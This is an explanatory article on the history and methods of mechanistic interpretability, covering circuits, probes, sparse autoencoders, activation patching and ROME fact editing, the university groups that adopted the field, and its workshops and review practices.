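# How mechanistic interpretability became an academic field

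## What mechanistic interpretability is and how it reached universities

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal components and computations. A neural network acquires its behaviour through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs fit the data. The engineers who trained the network can run and measure it, but they cannot directly read how it arrives at an answer, because nobody wrote the procedure down. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines MI as the study of these inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

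Most of the early work called mechanistic interpretability came from company laboratories and internet forums. From about 2022 the field spread into universities, where there was an older academic literature on the internals of language models. That literature is called NLP interpretability, after natural language processing, the study of computer systems that handle human language. Researchers in both groups use the same small set of technical terms.

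### The key to the cabinet

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. English requires "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both, so the model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information past the intervening words, and give the matching verb a higher probability.

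*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced how a model called Pythia-1B does this. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. It has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and 8,192 neurons, which process information at a single position.

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes while it processes an input. Activations change with every sentence, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. For example, some neurons in Pythia-1B take high values on "keys" and much lower ones on "key". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as being plural. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction. Yao and colleagues treated the 256 numbers that one attention head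 passes on as the coordinates of a point, and found that moving the point along a particular line changes "singular" to "plural". This line accounted for essentially all of the head's effect on the verb.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Yao and colleagues describe a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head (number 7 in layer 13) carries the signal to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there make the verb forms more or less likely. The researchers chose some of these neurons by hand and do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

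A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to study the same grammatical problem eight years earlier, on an LSTM, an older type of language model. They ran the network on 1,000 sentences, labelled every activation "singular" or "plural" according to the main verb, and trained classifiers to predict the label. A probe of the upper layer correctly identified the verb as singular or plural 90% of the time on sentences where the network went on to prefer the right verb, and 62% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, so Giulianelli and colleagues then used their probes to alter the activations mid-sentence. The network chose the right verb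 much more often after this change.

The last of the basic terms, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), answers a problem with neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. In a computer's memory, by contrast, most bytes stand for one thing, and an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of reports by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, concludes from the comparison that MI must find a way to split activations into pieces that people can understand separately. An SAE is an auxiliary network that attempts the split. It rewrites an activation **x** as

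**x** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + error,

where each **v** is a direction from a large learned set, each f says how strongly that direction is present, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the f values, so that most of them come out as zero for any given input.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used SAEs to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a smaller model of the same family. Their SAEs had 64 times as many directions as there were numbers in each activation. Fewer than 100 SAE units explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons, and paid raters found the SAE features easier to interpret. The SAEs' advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because the circuits also included some of the error terms, the part of the activation that the SAE failed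 to explain, and performance suffered badly when the researchers removed the most important of these. Yao and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of SAE features.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching tests whether a component causes a behaviour. The experimenter transplants an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output follows. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) lays the method out as three runs and a measurement. With the figures that Yao and colleagues report, which are averages over 192 sentence pairs, it goes like this:

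1. Clean run. Give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations. Score the output as the log probability of "is" minus the log probability of "are". The score is −3.48, so the model strongly prefers "are".
2. Altered run. Give it "The key to the cabinet". The score is now +3.48, which makes "is" about 32 times as probable as "are".
3. Swap. Run "The key to the cabinet" again, but overwrite the activation of one component, here the attention head in layer 13, with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.
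4. Measure. The score drops from +3.48 to −1.25. The model has read a singular subject and now prefers "are".

The swap covered 4.73 of the 6.96 distance between the two sentences, so this one head accounts for 68% of the change. When Yao and colleagues swapped the whole circuit, including its neurons, the share rose to 83%.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the direction of the swap affects what the result means. Moving a clean activation into the altered run, as above, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Moving an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and the two tests can disagree. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, and an experimenter who tried only that test would conclude that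 neither head matters. If the behaviour needs both heads, restoring only one changes nothing either.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two sentences. "Key" and "keys" differ in number, so the experiment finds components that handle number. It misses the components that predict a verb should come next, because they work identically in both runs.

Both difficulties came up in the best-known circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early open-weight model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified 26 attention heads that find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. To check the circuit, they kept those heads intact and replaced the activations of all the others with averages, which removed the information about who was who.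 The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's score, a measure of faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

But when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for the sets of heads whose removal would most undermine their explanation, and reported cases where the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original score. The Mary-and-John task still became a standard test case. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), for instance, reuses the sentences and the circuit to test SAEs.

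### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

All of these studies look inside a model, but researchers disagree about which of them are mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic".

| Use | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, leading from input to output |
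| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it tests causes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the MI community, whatever its method |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research in AI, especially on language models |

The 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues shows how the four definitions differ. Its probes meet the broad technical definition, and its intervention on the activations gives it a good claim to the narrow technical one. It meets the broad cultural definition but not the narrow one, because the researchers were NLP academics at the University of Amsterdam and the MI community did not yet exist. Some researchers would apply a stricter standard than any of the four and require a complete causal path from input to output, which, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, would exclude most early work from the MI community itself.

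What there is to explain depends on the definition of MI. Under either technical definition, academics were doing MI before it had a name, so it did not need to reach universities. Under the narrow cultural definition, a community from outside academia moved in. Under the broad cultural definition, the field can grow simply because established academics start calling their existing work MI. A rising count of university papers is consistent with all three accounts.

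Database searches add a further problem because they match words rather than topics. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, and got 23 results for 2024 with "mechanistic interpretability". They got five with "mechanistic interpretation" and "machine learning". In PubMed, the medical index, most results concerned mechanisms in medicine. Neither database includes the blog and forum posts where much of the early research appeared.

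### From 2016 to 2024

Academic work began with the same grammatical problem. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether LSTMs could match verbs to their subjects and concluded that they could capture a fair amount of grammar if trained specifically for it. Other researchers then looked for where in the network this ability lay. By 2018 these researchers had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and in 2020 ACL gave the subject a track at its main conference. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses causal mediation analysis, the method from which activation patching derives. Its acknowledgements list the Israel Science Foundation and a US National Science Foundation fellowship, so public research money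 was also supporting such work.

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI, and it first appeared in public in a series of articles that began in March 2020 on Distill, an online journal. The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), studied networks that classify images. It claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits recur in different models. Olah has since explained that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Saliency methods then dominated interpretability in computer vision, where circuit analysis was new.

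AI safety researchers took notice early. One contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping advanced AI under control, wrote in a post about *Zoom In* that its claims were concrete and testable enough that one might "build a field" on them.

In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned from images to language models, which NLP researchers had already been interpreting for five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the MI and NLP communities had little contact afterwards. Until mid-2023 the MI community shared most of its results on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many of its members had come from outside machine learning because they were concerned that advanced AI might threaten human survival, and some opposed publication because it might help developers build more dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know the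 community existed. One popular guide to MI credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two academic groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Papers from the community began to appear at academic conferences around 2023. One was the Mary-and-John study, by researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley. NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. In 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted the first academic workshop on MI, with organisers from both groups. By then many NLP researchers had adopted the label for their own work, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to money and student demand.

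In 2026, Yao and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and ETH Zurich cited both traditions in a single paragraph and called the field "(mechanistic) interpretability".

### What counts as institutionalization

A research area becomes institutionalized when it can continue without the people who started it. The signs are permanent posts and research groups, venues that review and publish the work, regular funding, shared equipment, textbooks and courses for newcomers, and common standards for judging results. An area can have some of these and lack others. The study by Yao and colleagues has university authors and a National Science Foundation grant, and it uses a public family of models with saved copies from every stage of training. But it has no agreed standard for measuring how well a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues, Marks and colleagues, and Yao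 and colleagues each calculate this differently.

No single kind of evidence covers all of these signs. Institutional records such as grant awards, job postings and workshop programmes can date the arrival of posts, money and venues, but not show that anyone worked differently as a result. Surveys, textbooks and syllabuses show what their authors consider settled enough to teach, which may be quite different from what researchers do in practice. Counts of papers show how widely a label is used, but they indicate the amount of research only if the search terms and databases catch the same kind of work from year to year.

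Two other kinds of evidence bear on the quality of the research. Controlled comparisons run several methods on the same task and can show which does better on that task, by the measure used. Replications and statistical re-tests can show whether a published result holds with a different prompt, model or random seed. Neither kind shows why researchers chose the method or published the result.

Evidence about motives comes from participants, who know things that databases don't record but also have positions to defend. Saphra and Wiegreffe, for example, write as academics on one side of the divide they describe. An argument that publication rewards changed the field should show that participants' accounts agree with the dates in the records and with a visible change in methods or topics. It should also rule out other possible causes, such as better models, cheaper tools and the research that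 companies chose to release.

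## Which university groups took it up, and by what routes

Some university groups studied the insides of neural networks for years before they called the work mechanistic interpretability. Others moved into the field from a different science, and some researchers entered it through AI safety training programmes. CVs, lab websites and author lists usually show which route someone took and roughly when.

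### Northeastern: from images to language

David Bau, who leads a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston, worked as a software engineer for more than twenty years before he started a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015. His early research was on images. Network Dissection (2017) was a method for estimating what each unit in a vision network responds to, using a dictionary of 1,197 human-labelled visual concepts. GAN Dissection (2019) added intervention. Bau and his colleagues found neurons for trees, doors and windows in a network that generates images, and could change the scene by forcing those neurons on or off. A year later they edited the weights of an image generator directly, treating one layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors.

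All of this work meets the broad technical definition of MI, and Network Dissection came out three years before *Zoom In*. Bau then spent a year in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard and joined Northeastern in 2022. By then he was applying the same ideas to language models.

### Locating and editing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a language model stores a fact and whether they could overwrite it. Kevin Meng, then an undergraduate, and Bau contributed equally. Their co-authors were Alex Andonian of MIT and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Haifa.

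To find the fact they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the input with random noise instead of swapping in a different word:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run the sentence again, but add noise to the vectors that represent "Space Needle" as they enter the network. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
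3. Repeat the noisy run while restoring a single saved activation, at one word position and one layer. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
4. Do this for every position and layer, and average over many facts.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Restoring the feed-forward parts at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention parts recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

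They then tested the idea by changing the weights. One matrix W in the feed-forward module turns an incoming vector **k**, which here represents the subject, into an output **v**, which represents what the model recalls about it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), calculates **k** for "Space Needle" by averaging over 50 random openings, searches for a **v** that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

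W′ = W + **u**(C⁻¹**k**)ᵀ, where **u** = (**v** − W**k**) / ((C⁻¹**k**)ᵀ**k**).

The edit changes only the matrix W, replacing it with W′. Multiplying W′ by **k** cancels the denominator and leaves W**k** + (**v** − W**k**) = **v**, so the model now retrieves the new fact. The matrix C summarises the vectors that Wikipedia text produces at the same point, and is included to limit the damage to everything else stored in W.

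On an existing test of 10,000 facts, ROME inserted the new answer 99.8% of the time, but ordinary further training (fine-tuning) managed 99.6%. Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each contains a false statement that the model initially finds unlikely, some rephrasings, and prompts about similar subjects whose facts should stay as they were. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, with the harmonic mean of the three tests in the last column:

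| Method | Prefers the new fact | Prefers it when rephrased | Keeps neighbouring facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME also scored highest on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with 91.5 against 68.7 for the next best method. "Prefers" is a fairly lenient standard, since the false answer only has to become more probable than the true one. Fifteen volunteers compared longer passages and found that ROME's text agreed with the inserted fact more often than text from the limited fine-tuning, but was somewhat less fluent. The edits also work in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in a new city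 won't necessarily name it when asked about landmarks there.

Edits generalised best in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues had also identified by tracing. They took this as confirmation that those layers stored the facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), from Google Research and the University of North Carolina, tested that inference one fact at a time. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly and tried editing each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better where the trace is stronger. The correlation between trace strength and editing success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that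 to 94.8%.

Those percentages need careful reading because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. Tracing did correlate with editing success when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, with a noisy subject and the true answer as the target. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

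The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts where to edit it. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store the fact, but not that the model stored it there before the edit. Tracing might still correctly locate where facts are stored, but successful edits can't be the evidence that it does.

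Bau's laboratory kept using the method. A sequel edits many facts at once, and another project adapts the approach to image generators, where it can reduce bias or remove offensive content. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), by Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, applies ROME to a model with a different architecture and tests which of three kinds of weight matrix can be edited.

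### When the label arrived

The 2022 paper ROME shows how awkwardly academic work fitted the new category. Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, credited it with activation patching in his popular guide to MI. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that he counted patching as MI but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic.

The dates in Bau's curriculum vitae suggest that he had contact with AI safety researchers before he adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". In 2020 and 2021 he spoke mostly to people in computer vision, graphics and related fields. In December 2022 he gave a keynote at a workshop on machine learning safety, and over the next six months he addressed the Harvard AI Alignment Team, an AI safety retreat for MIT and Harvard, and a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Even earlier, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had supported three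 of the four ROME authors with an AI alignment grant. None of Bau's peer-reviewed papers from 2022 to 2024 has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, but two from 2025 do, so a search of titles would date his laboratory's entry into the field to three years after ROME.

Bau now lists eleven doctoral students and seven postdoctoral researchers in his laboratory, including one who joins in October 2026. Three of the seven postdoctoral researchers have left. Aaron Mueller became a professor at Boston University, Samuel Marks went to Anthropic, and Chris Wendler went to World Labs. Bau also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service for remote experiments on large models.

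### ARBOR

With NDIF's tools, Bau has started an open collaboration called ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research). It studies reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*, Bau says anyone, from professors to industry researchers, can contribute through public discussion boards on the code-sharing site GitHub. Early discussions covered deceptive behaviour and how models check their own work and backtrack. More than 30 people had taken part, some in international groups that met by video call.

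Bau argues for ARBOR on the grounds that whenever a new model comes out, several laboratories separately examine the same basic things inside it and publish papers with very similar conclusions. He would rather they did the groundwork together in public, although he doesn't expect every project to become public. The participants still hope to turn their discussions into published research, so ARBOR keeps the usual academic reward while trying to reduce the duplication that comes with it. Having thirty participants is a sign of interest, but showing that ARBOR reduces duplication would require comparing what laboratories publish about a new model with and without it.

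### The language researchers

Belinkov was already working on language. He received his doctorate from MIT in 2018, according to the Israel Young Academy, and his Technion profile describes a thesis on the internal representations of translation and speech recognition systems. He also co-founded BlackboxNLP. Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* includes work by his students that would suit an MI workshop, on individual neurons in language models (2022) and on how information flows through transformers (2024), the type of network behind most current language models.

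In 2023 he objected publicly that a new paper on controlling models through their internals had ignored about five years of relevant work. He also invited MI researchers to submit to NLP conferences, saying that shared venues would help the community grow. Bau's publication list has ten peer-reviewed papers with Belinkov between 2022 and 2026, and by 2025 the two were using the MI label in their joint work. Tal Haklay, one of Belinkov's doctoral students, presented their joint paper *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* that summer.

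Belinkov has kept his older interest in linguistics alongside the new label. His 2026 journal article with Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle, included in his Technion publication list, examines whether language models have separate mechanisms for formal and functional language skills. His current aims are more practical. According to Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), he is on sabbatical at Harvard's Kempner Institute, where he works on detecting false answers in advance and deleting private or dangerous information from models. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) complained that methods still concentrate on simple tasks and small models, and called for more automation.

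Other groups have a similar history:

- **Harvard.** Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote a 2021 paper on BERT, an earlier language model, that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as evidence that one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. They later worked with Bau on *Emergent World Representations* (2023), a study of a model trained on a synthetic task.
- **Tel Aviv.** Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers act as memories, with a key that selects an entry and a value that the layer returns. Meng and colleagues built ROME on a variant of this idea.
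- **Stanford.** Atticus Geiger was first author of one of the two 2020 papers that introduced activation patching to neural networks. He has since worked on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated one, and the Stanford group's distributed alignment search grew out of it. Christopher Potts co-wrote *CausalGym* (2024), which compares causal methods on linguistic tasks.
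- **Brown.** Ellie Pavlick supervised the doctoral student Jack Merullo, with Bau on his committee. In 2026 she and Bau published a joint paper on how language models represent the task they have been given.

Geva and Geiger helped organise the 2024 ICML workshop, so they had taken up the label by then. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the label's spread among NLP researchers to money, student demand and a wish to signal engagement with the newer community. On student demand, they quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who observed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about MI.

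### Physicists and safety trainees

Max Tegmark's group at MIT came to the field from physics and had no earlier research programme on linguistic structure to rename. Tegmark also helped organise the ICML workshop, and he and Bau were among the founders of a regional series, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2024 paper by Marks and Tegmark as an example of MI research that uses linear probes, one of the oldest tools in the NLP literature. They warn that such probes are open to the same criticisms NLP researchers had made of probing years earlier, including the lack of causal evidence.

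The routes also overlap in Marks's career. After working with Tegmark, he was a postdoctoral researcher with Bau, and he is now a research scientist at Anthropic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe identify MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) as a key point of entry since 2021 for newcomers without a background in machine learning. MATS pairs trainees, whom it calls scholars, with experienced mentors. In summer 2024 it had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors and ran a ten-week research period in Berkeley. Mechanistic interpretability was only one of the subjects, along with evaluations, governance and methods for supervising AI systems.

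Some of that cohort's work is hard to distinguish from university research. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager worked with Marks and Nanda on a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) adapted from an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the study of subject-verb agreement by Marks, Rager and colleagues. Karvonen and Rager also wrote a paper with Bau on SAEs in models of board games, which appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Other scholars developed a new way to train SAEs and analysed small networks that had learned operations from group theory.

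So MATS trainees do write academic papers with academic co-authors, but a list of papers doesn't show how many then take doctoral or faculty posts. Some people have moved from the MI community into universities. Andy Arditi, first author of a 2024 study with Nanda on how models refuse requests, is now one of Bau's doctoral students. People trained in the field also go to work outside universities. Another scholar from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, an organisation that builds interpretability tools, and two of the three postdoctoral researchers who have left Bau's laboratory went to companies.

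Mueller's move to Boston University is the exception among the three. He was first author of both MIB and a survey of MI for language research, written with Bau and Belinkov, and he can now train his own students, which is one way the field can produce new researchers.

### Groups that leave fewer traces

The groups with the most visible records are also closely connected. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists Bau, Geva, Geiger, Tegmark and Wattenberg among its 29 authors. Anyone who follows the co-authors of one will soon find the rest, and may get the impression that the field consists of a few laboratories around Boston and some collaborators in Israel and California.

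Some European groups are outside that circle. At Saarland University in Germany, Michael Hahn and colleagues developed InversionView, a method for reading information from activations. It won second prize at the ICML workshop (Saarland University, *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, 2024). Fazl Barez, another organiser of that workshop, was a doctoral student in Edinburgh. Other European work includes the 2018 experiments in Amsterdam that altered activations and the 2026 agreement study from ETH Zurich.

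Universities announce prizes but seldom mention rejected papers. The Technion and Tel Aviv groups are in Asia, but both publish in English at the big American-led conferences and have ties to Boston. A group in Beijing, Seoul or Bengaluru that published elsewhere, or called its work "model analysis", could be just as active but absent from the records that include these two groups. Former students who left the subject are also harder to find than those who became professors.

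These cases show that each route exists, but not how many groups took it or whether established laboratories outnumber new ones. To count them properly, a researcher would have to start from a fixed list of departments, read what their members publish whether or not they call it mechanistic, and track their students after they leave.

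## Workshops, conference tracks and peer review

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. They submit finished papers, anonymous reviewers judge them, and the conference publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings. These papers count towards jobs and grants much as journal articles do in other sciences. Most large conferences also host workshops, usually one-day meetings on a single subject with their own organisers and reviewers.

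BlackboxNLP, a workshop on NLP interpretability, began in November 2018, and the area's first conference track followed in July 2020, according to a timeline by Wiegreffe (2024). Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many researchers in the area had previously struggled to find an audience. BlackboxNLP immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and in 2023 Belinkov said it had been the largest in NLP for several years.

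So when MI researchers began to look for academic venues, a large one already existed for very similar work. Few of them used it.

### ACL's preprint rule

One obstacle was a rule about preprints, the versions of papers that researchers post online before or during review. Starting in 2018, ACL's *Submission, Review and Citation Policy* barred authors from posting or updating a preprint under their own names between one month before the submission deadline and the decision. ACL rejected papers that broke the rule. If the deadline was 15 February, an author could post a preprint in early January, but one who posted on 1 February could not submit the paper.

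The policy was meant to stop reviewers from finding out whose work they were judging. It suited people who wrote for conference deadlines, but not a community that shared results on forums as soon as it had them. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the policy discouraged MI researchers from submitting.

ACL abolished the waiting period starting with its 15 February 2024 deadline. Authors must still remove their names from the submission, but they may post and discuss the work elsewhere. The organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop now follow the same approach, and under their 2026 *Call for Papers* they accept papers regardless of when the preprint was posted.

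The ACL rule can't fully explain why MI researchers stayed away from NLP venues, because a group of MI researchers and academics set up a new workshop at a machine learning conference only months after ACL dropped the rule. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the MI community simply preferred machine learning venues. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that the community's efforts to publish did not extend to specialist NLP venues. The panellists discussed the divide between the MI and NLP communities, but a year later Saphra and Wiegreffe described it as still unresolved.

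Ending the rule also had a drawback. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher tracked preprints for 47,000 publications and analysed 1,900 peer reviews. By 2025 the more elite institutions were posting preprints of 52% of their papers, compared with 36% elsewhere, and reviewers who knew the authors' identities gave inflated scores to work from elite institutions. The study covers NLP as a whole, but if the same is true of interpretability papers, the change that made ACL easier for MI researchers to enter may have helped the well-known laboratories most.

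### Vienna, July 2024

The new Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met in Vienna on 27 July 2024, during ICML. Five of its seven organisers listed university affiliations. Bau gave the first talk and Olah gave the last by video link. Saphra sat on the panel with researchers from Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI. The organisers wrote on the workshop's website that industry and academia were working separately, with slightly different notation and terminology, and that they wanted to bring the two together.

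NEMI, the regional New England series, had a similar mix. Saphra and Wiegreffe include it and the ICML workshop among the MI meetings where long-standing NLP interpretability researchers often spoke.

The Vienna organisers received 143 submissions and accepted 93, or 65%. They gave prizes or honourable mentions to five papers, three of them about how to test or measure the field's methods. One of the three applied statistical hypothesis tests to circuits, and another examined problems with the counterfactual comparisons that patching relies on.

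Submitting to an academic workshop was a little harder for people outside universities. Everyone needed an account on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews, and anyone without an institutional email address could wait up to two weeks for approval. The submission period lasted only 17 days, though the organisers warned people to register early.

### What the organisers asked for

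The 2024 call had six headings: new techniques, exploratory analysis, superposition (the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions), applications, automation and basic science. Most of the examples came from the research programme on circuits, features and SAEs that Olah's group had started. But the organisers also repeated a common criticism, that the field concentrated on cherry-picked toy tasks, and asked for cases where MI could beat simpler methods such as fine-tuning in a "fair fight". They welcomed negative results, software and tutorials. Reviewers were to judge submissions on originality, technical strength and relevance.

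Two workshops in 2025 took up subjects that had been side issues in Vienna. The first was about vision. Mechanistic interpretability got its name from work on image networks, but the organisers knew of no earlier workshop on it at a computer vision conference, they wrote in *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund. They thought existing interpretability workshops were mostly about language models, and put this down to the closer connection between language research and AI safety. Their workshop took place at CVPR, the main American computer vision conference. In their *Call for Papers*, they asked for work on visualising components, editing models to make them safer or less biased, and finding out why models fail.

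The second was usefulness. The organisers of the Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025 wanted findings that could help with false answers, bias or attacks on models, and comparisons with alternatives such as fine-tuning and prompting. They were interested in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. They didn't limit the call to mechanistic work, and they invited papers arguing that usefulness should not be a goal of interpretability.

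The MI workshop returned in December 2025, at NeurIPS. In their call for papers, the organisers set a general test of whether a paper improved researchers' ability to understand neural networks by using the networks' internal states (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). This test is close to the broad technical definition of MI, and both a 2018 probing study and a 2025 circuit analysis would easily pass it.

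The standards of evidence became more specific at the same time. In *Reminder* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers invited replications and critiques, among other work, and said they would assess reproducibility. They would accept a paper with inconclusive results if it clearly set out its weaknesses, but not one that played down or left out significant limitations. Under the 2024 criteria, a careful replication would have scored badly on originality. In 2026, the BlackboxNLP organisers added a track for reproducing published results. They say such work is typically hard to publish.

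The organisers of the third edition, in Seoul in July 2026, invited work on methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, promised a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Roughly, ambitious researchers hope to reverse-engineer networks in full, while pragmatic ones want to understand the internals well enough to solve a particular problem.

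BlackboxNLP has changed less. Mechanistic interpretability is one of 16 topics on its 2026 list, alongside formal languages, the linguistic properties of word representations and methods borrowed from neuroscience. Its organisers include Belinkov, Mueller and a postdoctoral researcher from Northeastern, so at least some people now run or speak at both kinds of meeting. The ninth edition will take place in Budapest at the end of October 2026.

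This is evidence of what organisers wanted. They wrote the rules on limitations and reproducibility, but hundreds of volunteer reviewers had to apply them.

### Archival and non-archival review

An archival venue publishes the papers it accepts, and authors generally can't publish the same paper again elsewhere. A non-archival workshop presents papers without formally publishing them, so authors can collect comments on early work and then submit it to a conference. Karvonen, Rager and their co-authors did this with their study of board-game models, which received an honourable mention at a workshop in Vienna before it appeared at NeurIPS.

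The rules differ from one workshop to the next:

| Workshop | Publishes papers formally? | Takes papers already accepted elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| MI, ICML 2024 | No | No, except from other non-archival venues |
| Vision, CVPR 2025 | Yes, on one of two tracks | Yes, on the other track |
| Actionable interpretability, ICML 2025 | No | Yes, from the ICML 2025 main conference |
| MI, ICML 2026 | No | Yes, including ICML 2026 papers |
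| BlackboxNLP 2026 | Yes, full papers | Yes, as two-page abstracts |

Review at a main conference takes longer and gives authors more chance to answer reviewers. At ICML in 2026, reviewers first bid on the papers they wanted to review, and an area chair oversaw each group of reviews. The authors could then reply, the reviewers could respond, and the authors could write once more, with a limit of 5,000 characters each time. If a reviewer asked for another baseline or a larger model, the authors could run the experiment and report the result before the decision.

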